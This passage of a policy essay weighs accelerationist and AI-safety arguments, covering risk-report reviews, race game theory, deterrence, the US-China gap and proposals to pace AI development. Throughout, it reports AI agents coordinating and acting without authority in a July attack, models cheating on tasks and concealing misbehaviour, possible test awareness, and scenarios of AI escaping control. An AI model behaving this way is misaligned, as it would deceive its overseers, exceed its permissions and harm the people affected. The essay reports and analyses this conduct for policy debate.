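Verdon has said that current AI systems have little interest in persisting. The behaviour of the July agents gives this some support, because some of them deliberately ended their own runs to collect information for the others. But their willingness to do this for a shared goal didn't make them any easier to control.

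### Why the harm has been limited

The victims of these incidents lost some data and spent considerable time on repairs, but the known damage is tiny compared with what safety advocates fear. Accelerationists can fairly point this out, and the independent reviews broadly agree with them about the present.

In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Its reasons were that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned everywhere without anyone noticing, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if something did go wrong. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed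 been low as of July.

Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was light and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

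The reason models were judged safe matters more than the judgment itself, because it affects whether they will stay safe. If training had given them good aims, or if safeguards worked, they might remain safe as they improved. But if they are safe because they can't do very much, that protection disappears as developers make them more capable, and developers have released stronger models since July.

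A second review bears on Andreessen's question about how we would know that a danger zone was near. Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research, which could make AI improve faster than people can check it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Warning thresholds of the kind Andreessen asked for therefore now exist, but Anthropic sets this one for itself and had updated it since its previous risk report. Even with extensive access to private data, outside experts could not say for certain whether the models had crossed it.

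### Signs that developers can fix the faults

Some evidence favours the accelerationist belief that people make a technology safe by building it and correcting its faults. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

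If this works on larger models, faster AI progress could also speed up alignment research, and a pause would delay both. That is one of the better arguments for speed. But the experiment dealt with faults that people had already identified and could measure, and the most dangerous faults may be ones nobody has thought to measure. The agents also weren't fully trustworthy, since Claude tried to cheat 2.4% of the time, according to a headline in Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026).

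Developers have also become more open about their models' faults. When OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 cheated and concealed misbehaviour, METR called this "a reassuring sign" of the company's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The July attack is a reason for less confidence in that ability, however, because OpenAI failed to notice hundreds of its own agents attacking another company.

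Low cheating rates in tests may also understate how often models cheat, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### The record of earlier warnings

Some earlier fears about AI have not come true. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It released larger versions over the next nine months, and then the full model, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 now looks harmless, and OpenAI was clearly too worried about it. But OpenAI was worried about misuse, not extinction, and the nine-month delay did the public very little harm.

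The pause letter of March 2023 is a more important case. No major laboratory paused, developers trained many models more powerful than GPT-4, and no disaster followed. How much this counts against the signatories depends on what they expected. If carrying on had brought a 50% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of reaching December 2026 without one would have been only about 8%, so the outcome is strong evidence against an estimate that high. At 5% a year, the chance would have been about 83%, so the outcome is very little evidence against that estimate. The letter itself gave no date for a disaster and asked for time to develop shared safety rules.

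Other warnings have come true. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, warned that a system might find ways to earn a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The July agents did this on a large scale. A fair assessment would therefore separate predictions about how AI systems behave, some of which have been accurate, from predictions of imminent disaster, which have not been.

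### From incidents to extinction

The incidents could be used to calculate a new p(doom). A sceptic who in 2023 gave each of the five parts of the scenario a 10% chance, assuming that the ones before it had happened, would have put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the sceptic now treated disobedience, coordination and unauthorised access as certain, that estimate would rise a thousandfold to 0.1², or 1 in 100.

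A catastrophe would require much stronger versions of each behaviour seen so far, such as coordination that stays hidden for months, or access to systems whose owners are actively defending them. The weak versions make the strong ones more likely, but not certain. Sceptics should therefore raise their estimate of the risk, though nobody knows by how much.

The samples are unrepresentative too. Many of the worst cases come from hacking tests with safeguards switched off, and impossible tasks set off the July incident, so the rates probably exaggerate how badly agents behave in everyday use. But we know only about the misbehaviour that somebody detected. We would most like to know whether the agents would have done something much worse under different circumstances, and Wijk and colleagues were not asked to find that out.

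The incidents leave much of the accelerationist case intact. They don't show how many lives AI might save or what China will do, and they don't make a government monopoly on AI any safer. Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue that nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance of extinction.

Accelerationists would make a similar mistake if they treated the limited harm so far as evidence that a superintelligence would be safe. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) thinks that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", and he would find it a close call whether to trust the considered values of the model Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical human. But he remains very worried about future systems. These opinions are consistent because people can still check most of what today's models do, while it is much less clear how they would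 check the work of a system that understood that work far better than they did.

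## When is it a good argument that a rival will build it first?

Someone could accept all the worrying evidence about today's AI systems and still want to develop AI quickly, because a less trustworthy rival might otherwise reach superintelligence first. Andreessen makes this argument near the end of his 2023 essay for a16z. He writes that China's Communist Party sees AI as a tool for "authoritarian population control" and plans to spread it abroad through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and consumer apps. He therefore wants the West to drive AI into its economy and society "as fast and hard as we possibly can".

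He says Ronald Reagan won the Cold War with the same strategy, and Guzman (2023) quotes one of his closing lines, "We win, they lose". But Reagan also negotiated. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other.

### What the argument assumes

The argument that a rival will build AI first concludes that a country shouldn't slow down even if AI is dangerous. It rests on five premises, and which part of the case fails depends on which premise is false.

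| Premise | If it is false |
|---|---|
| The rival will not slow down, whatever we do | Slowing down need not mean slowing down alone |
| Slowing down would cost us the lead | We can take more care and still arrive first |
| Arriving first brings a lasting advantage | Coming second is a setback we can recover from |
| The rival's success would be much worse than ours | Winning isn't worth much extra risk |
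| We can control what we build | Nobody benefits from our arriving first |

The second and third premises are hard to combine. If the rival is only a few months behind, our advantage will last only a few months, unless something happens in that time that the rival can't copy, steal or prevent. So the argument works best if progress near the end is extremely sudden.

The first premise is easy to get wrong because rivals keep secrets. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb largely because they feared Germany would build one first. In late 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German project was far from building a bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued.

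Andreessen takes the fifth premise for granted because he thinks AI has no goals. The argument is more interesting when made by people who do fear a loss of control but still think racing is the lesser evil.

### A worked example

The premises are matters of degree, so it helps to put numbers on them. Let success by our own country be worth 1, catastrophe 0, and success by the rival v. At full speed we are certain to win but run a 10% risk of catastrophe, so full speed is worth 0.90. Going slowly cuts our risk to 4% but gives the rival a chance q of winning, and the rival runs a 10% risk. Slowing down is better if

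(1 − q) × 0.96 + q × 0.90v > 0.90

| Value of the rival's success (v) | Slowing is better if q is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 6% |
| 0.5 | about 12% |
| 0.9 | 40% |

The verdict therefore depends heavily on v, which people rarely state. One way to judge v is to imagine a gamble. Someone who sets v at 0.5 should be indifferent between a safe success by the rival and a coin toss between their own country's success and catastrophe. If catastrophe means human extinction, few people would accept that coin toss, even if they strongly dislike the Chinese government.

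Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, faced this kind of choice when physicists wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. The paper calls this an extreme position, and its own argument doesn't rely on it.

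The example also assumes that going slowly reduces our risk substantially. If it cut the risk only from 10% to 9%, the break-even q at v = 0.5 would fall from about 12% to about 2%. A safety advocate who wants a country to give up part of its lead therefore has to explain what developers would do with the extra time.

On the other hand, the example favors speed too much by assuming that full speed guarantees victory. If the rival had a 10% chance of winning even against our full speed, then at v = 0.5 slowing down would be better as long as it raised that chance to no more than about 21%. The choice depends on how much slowing down adds to the rival's chance.

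The calculation also leaves out the risk of war and any harm from delay other than the rival's progress. It allows only two speeds, although a country could slow down one dangerous project and speed up everything else. Most importantly, it treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, when the rival is probably making the same calculation about us.

### How competition reduces safety

Competitors in a race choose how much risk to take, and each one's choice affects the others'. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise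 causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e is their enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. (In the worked example, v is the same as 1 − e.)

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful team is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

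s = μ / (en)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It improves when μ is large, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and his co-authors repeated the analysis for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, where the most a team can gain by dropping all precautions equals the largest possible gap in skill, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

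| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is only just ahead takes hardly any precautions.

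Adding teams can reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With μ (the importance of skill relative to risk-taking) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. This supports the accelerationists' preference for many developers, but only in special conditions.

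The percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts. The model also assumes that any team willing to be slow enough can make its AI perfectly safe, which no developer can promise today. The finding about knowledge is awkward for safety advocates, because inspections that reassure two rivals may also show them how close the race is. But Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build enough trust for an agreement.

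### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who call a race inevitable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. The alternative is a stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other does, and a hare otherwise.

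An AI race can be either game, depending on how dangerous AI is. Using the scale of the worked example, with v at 0.5, we can suppose that a pause by both countries is worth 0.90 to each. If both race, they are equally likely to win, and if only one races, it wins. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

With a 5% risk of catastrophe, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

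| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.48, 0.95 |
| **A races** | 0.95, 0.48 | 0.71, 0.71 |

With a 20% risk, it is a stag hunt:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.40, 0.80 |
| **A races** | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.60 |

In the first game, A gains by racing even if B has paused, so an agreement to pause needs some way to punish cheating. In the second, racing alone is worth only 0.80, so A prefers to keep the agreement as long as it expects B to do the same. A's preference changes at a risk of 10%, where racing alone is worth as much as a joint pause.

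How much A fears B's victory doesn't determine which game they are playing. Greater fear means a lower v, which makes it worse for A to pause alone but doesn't change what A gets from a joint pause or from racing alone. It does mean that A needs more confidence that B will pause. In the second game, A should pause only if it thinks B is at least 67% likely to do so. That threshold would be 80% if v were 0, and 29% if v were 0.9. So somebody who thinks a Chinese victory would be terrible has a good reason to demand strict verification, but hasn't shown that an agreement is impossible.

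### Why winning might defeat the purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would be a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They work out what else would follow from two assumptions needed to justify a race, without trying to estimate how dangerous superintelligence is. One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, big enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. The other is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

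If both assumptions are true, a Chinese government that saw the United States getting close would have a reason to attack its data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this danger in three ways, but each has a problem. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing. The project might stay secret, though that is unlikely because it needs so much construction and electricity. Or China might expect to win, which would mean a very close race with no time to spare for safety. Spying makes the situation worse, because American speed helps China if it can steal the finished model, and being unable to steal it would give China more reason to attack.

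A decisive advantage also makes the technology harder to control. If progress were gradual, other countries could keep up or intervene, so one country could pull far ahead only through a sudden leap. That would leave the least time to test whether the system was under control. And an AI that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could presumably also defeat the American ones if it escaped.

The last danger is that whoever controlled the system, perhaps one company or one part of the government, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. An American victory might then end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

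This is a strong reply to people who want to race because they think the winner will dominate the world. It is weaker against people who want to stay ahead for ordinary commercial and military reasons, and Katzke and Futerman say a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. But if winning the race would bring only a modest advantage, that can hardly justify a 10% risk of catastrophe.

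Their argument also has to work for leaders who don't trust each other, and their own example shows how hard that is. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of an AI if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. Only an agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would change that decision.

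Katzke and Futerman think that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough for a joint pause. In their payoff table, a joint pause is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, a joint race 1 and pausing alone 0. A country should then cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do so. But they score pausing alone only one point below a joint race. Someone who feared conquest might score it −10, and the country would then have to be about 58% sure that the other would cooperate. They are right that verification doesn't need to be perfect, but it would have to be better than their table suggests.

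### Deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman list a possible attack on a superintelligence project among the dangers of a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope that the threat of such an attack will prevent a race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote it. They call this kind of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear standoff.

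If one country tries to build superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it succeeds or loses control, so they have a reason to stop it. They could start by spying on the project, then secretly sabotage its training runs, then openly attack data centres or power stations with cyberweapons, and as a last resort use missiles. Defence is difficult because data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long. A country that expects sabotage therefore has little reason to start such a project.

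If MAIM works, the rival argument's third premise no longer holds, because nobody can arrive first without the others' consent. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this more realistic than a voluntary moratorium, since armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger a halt. They also fear that without some restraint, officials would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind. By comparison, they report that Compton set the limit for an acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

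"Superintelligence Strategy" acknowledges that countries would have to work to keep the standoff stable. It recommends that they agree in advance on what counts as escalation, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody mistakes an ordinary chatbot service for an attempt to build superintelligence.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but find it implausible that deterrence could stop progress permanently. They also warn of military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

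Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung develop these doubts further in a later paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, which lowers the risk of a preventive war but also weakens the deterrent. If one side then saw clear signs that the other's AI was improving itself rapidly, it might accept a risk like the one the United States took in the Cuban missile crisis.

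Unlike nuclear deterrence, which has to prevent the unmistakable act of launching a weapon, MAIM has to prevent a gradual activity that resembles ordinary business. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count and its abilities are hard to measure. One side could attack a harmless project by mistake, or wait too long for clear evidence. MAIM may well describe how governments would behave in a crisis, but relying on it as a plan would be risky.

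### When one side is ahead

In the games above, both countries are equally strong. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extended the work of Armstrong and colleagues to two states, one of which may be ahead. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. A state that pauses loses speed but can still win. Victory is worth 1 and catastrophe costs C, which can be greater than 1. They found four possible situations:

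- **Preemption:** both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe.
- **Trust:** each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, as in a stag hunt.
- **Safe harmony:** both states pause.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Their formulas give the boundaries for two equal states competing for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, with little uncertainty about who would win with a given advantage (an uncertainty parameter of 0.1). Both states race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, whether they race depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state should pause even if the other is racing. On the worked example's scale, the boundaries are at v values of about 0.6 and 0.9.

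Subversion is the most interesting case for the rival argument because the laggard will race whatever the leader does, and the leader should still pause. Suppose the leader would have a 90% chance of winning if both states made the same choice, and about a 67% chance if it paused while the laggard raced. When C is between about 1.0 and 3.7, the extra safety from pausing is worth more to the leader than the lost chance of victory. So even certainty that a rival won't slow down isn't enough to show that we shouldn't slow down either.

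These results depend on generous assumptions. Roussel and colleagues took the 15% from expert surveys, which have weaknesses, and no real pause would make superintelligence completely safe. The game also has only one round and ends when somebody wins. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. They accept that there is limited room for a moratorium now, but argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously. Their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

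*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy institute RAND, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler game. Two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them is assumed to succeed. The countries tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though the countries may still race. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), found that existential risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

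The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share many parts. In all of them, the choice to race depends on how the value of winning compares with the danger of trying, and none provides a way to measure either. They do show that anyone who says "we have to race" is making a claim about the size of the risk as well as about China. Leaders also act on the risk they perceive, so one who thinks the risk is 1% will race even if the true figure is 20%.

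### How the argument can make itself true

In a stag hunt, each side's choice depends on what it expects from the other, so talk of a race can start one. In the game with a 20% risk, both countries pause if each thinks the other is 75% likely to pause. Suppose American leaders announce that they are racing for dominance, and China now thinks the US is only 60% likely to pause. China will race, and the Americans will take this as proof that they were right about China.

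Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, but they see a real danger that it could feel compelled to if people came to believe a race was under way. In his essay, which Guzman quotes, Andreessen called on American companies, scientists and the government to drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance". A Chinese official could use the same sentence, with the names changed, to argue that China should race.

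Accelerationists can reply that polite language won't restrain a government that has already decided to race, and that a country that assumes its rival has good intentions could lose everything. These are good reasons to watch China closely and stay capable of moving fast, but not to announce a race before finding out whether China wants one.

### What to do with a lead

The rival argument supports building a lead, but a lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case for racing in June 2024. Rendall and colleagues quote his view that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could "cash in" part of it for extra alignment work at the critical moment. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports him to some extent. In it, a leader who knows everyone's capability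 takes more precautions when its lead is bigger. By this reasoning, following Andreessen's advice to go as fast as possible would waste much of the value of being ahead.

Rendall and colleagues object that under Aschenbrenner's plan, China might attack before the United States could use its lead, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. The plan also needs a government that wants to use its lead to work on safety, and they say that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A country in the lead can always find a reason to wait a little longer before slowing down, especially if it isn't sure how far ahead it is.

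If several American companies are only weeks apart, any one that used the country's lead over China to slow down would fall behind its domestic rivals. A rule that bound all of them could solve this, as long as it delayed them by less than the national lead. Accelerationists usually argue against regulation by saying that a rival will build it first, but the same argument can sometimes support regulation.

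The argument also supports measures that protect a lead without reducing safety, such as guarding models against theft and limiting a rival's access to advanced chips. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise people who warn that safety rules would let China win but who also oppose limits on chip exports and want American companies to release their best models openly. If the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the others, it makes little sense to give a rival the means to build it, though spreading American chips and models so that the world depends on them may be sensible in ordinary commercial competition.

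A country can also make second place less dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become more resilient and better able to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, however fast AI progresses. In the worked example, this would raise v. If better defences raised v from 0.5 to 0.9, full speed would become the better choice only once the chance of losing the race exceeded 40%, instead of about 12%.

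## How close is China, and could both countries slow down?

The United States can give up no more than its current lead over China, and nobody knows exactly how large that lead is. Published estimates differ widely because some compare finished models and others compare the machines needed to build the next ones.

### Measuring the lead

Comparisons of finished models give the shortest estimates of China's lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model is released, so the estimate depends on the date it is made.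 It also shows only how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Kimi's successor might need more or less than three months to reach the 368 points of Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model on 3 December.

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI looked at hacking ability alone and found a wider gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models. The difference is partly due to timing, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights weren't out yet. Companies may also focus their training on ordinary programming, which has far more customers than hacking.

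Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. It also estimates that open models double their task length every 3.9 months and closed models every 5.5. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but trends in AI seldom stay that steady. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues warn against using any single set of tests to track the gap over the years, because each test suits the models of its own period.

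The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) cites another Epoch estimate, that Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. They can use somewhat more because they also rent chips abroad.

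China can be only months behind with so few chips because following takes fewer resources than leading. Chinese developers learn from published research and from the outputs of American models, and a single training run needs only a small part of a country's chips. Chips matter more for running many copies of a model at once. As AI systems take over more of AI research, a country with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many of these systems, so the American lead could widen even if today's models are nearly equal.

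None of these measures covers models that companies keep private. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and OpenAI never released the prototype behind most of the July attack. The true gap is the public gap, plus the time American companies hold a model back, minus the time Chinese companies do. If the Americans typically waited four months and the Chinese one, a public gap of three months would mean a true gap of six. Outsiders don't know how long either side actually waits. If Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model, China would immediately close most of the gap, however large it was.

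In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should treat a small lead in AI models as decisive when a country's power also depends on manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances. I think he is right about the present, since a three-month lead in chatbots wouldn't win a war unless AI progress suddenly became much faster.

### What China is trying to do

Much of what Andreessen says about the Communist Party's use of AI for control is fair, and Chinese rules from 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". But a government could do all of this with ordinary AI. The rival argument also depends on China trying to reach superintelligence first, and the evidence for that is thinner.

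China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and it included military uses. More recent policy concentrates on putting AI to use. The "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. This would be an odd priority if China's leaders believed that whoever built the first superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage.

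China's leaders also talk about safety more than Andreessen's account suggests. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI, and a national safety framework published that September lists loss of human control among the dangers. Hyams reports that in September 2026 the head of the Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, argued that AI threatens party rule and called for more control. Chen's concern differs from that of safety advocates, but a party afraid of losing control of its citizens also has good reason to fear AI that nobody controls.

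Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China was racing to superintelligence, and that Americans who acted as if it were might bring such a race about. The American belief in such a race is fairly recent. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, general concern about misuse of advanced AI turned into concern about China in particular in 2021 and 2022. Sweeping export controls followed in October 2022.

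Some evidence suggests that China does want to build superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that it was his company's ultimate goal. Official documents may also leave out what a government most wants to hide. And China's emphasis on applications is weaker evidence to the contrary than it looks, because a country that can't get enough chips has to concentrate on using AI well, whether or not it wants to build superintelligence.

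The documents are better evidence of what China is doing now than of what it would do if it had more chips or thought the United States was about to pull decisively ahead. At present, China seems to be following the United States closely and at low cost. That is a reason to doubt, though not to rule out, that China would race ahead alone if the United States slowed down.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

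Donald Trump hosted Xi at the White House in late September 2026. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but the two sides agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. They had already held a first conversation on AI during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

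The American statement calls the new talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese one calls them an AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both, explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. So the two governments have not announced negotiations about superintelligence in the usual sense.

The two countries did not agree to slow AI development either. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said that AI must develop under human control. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

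The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower promise, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

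The incident channel is useful even to people who want to develop AI faster. If a swarm of American AI agents like the one in July broke into Chinese hospitals or power stations, Beijing would urgently need to know whether Washington had ordered it. But days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

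### Amodei's case for pacing

Less than two weeks before the Washington summit, Amodei (2026), the head of one of the leading AI companies, had asked for much more. *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that the July attack had convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast has a date, which is more than Andreessen's opponents gave him in 2023, but it is about what a swarm could do, and a swarm could have that ability and never use it.

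His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

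Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei also explained how developers would use the extra time, which advocates of a pause often leave vague. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the faults that matter. Researchers can now study those faults in current models, and he believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

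Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow the race, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei made the proposal. Karpf's suspicion is reasonable, since the leading company gains if everyone holds their position. It is also a reason to have somebody else set the limits, which Amodei later proposed.

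*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, sets out principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models and submit to audits and embedded evaluators. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

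Amodei still accepts the rival argument. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking China's cooperation on safety. Anthropic similarly says in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must lead and that their advantage in computing power puts them in a strong position. Amodei and many accelerationists therefore agree about the danger from China but disagree about how much of the lead to give up for safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei's answer to them, which is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

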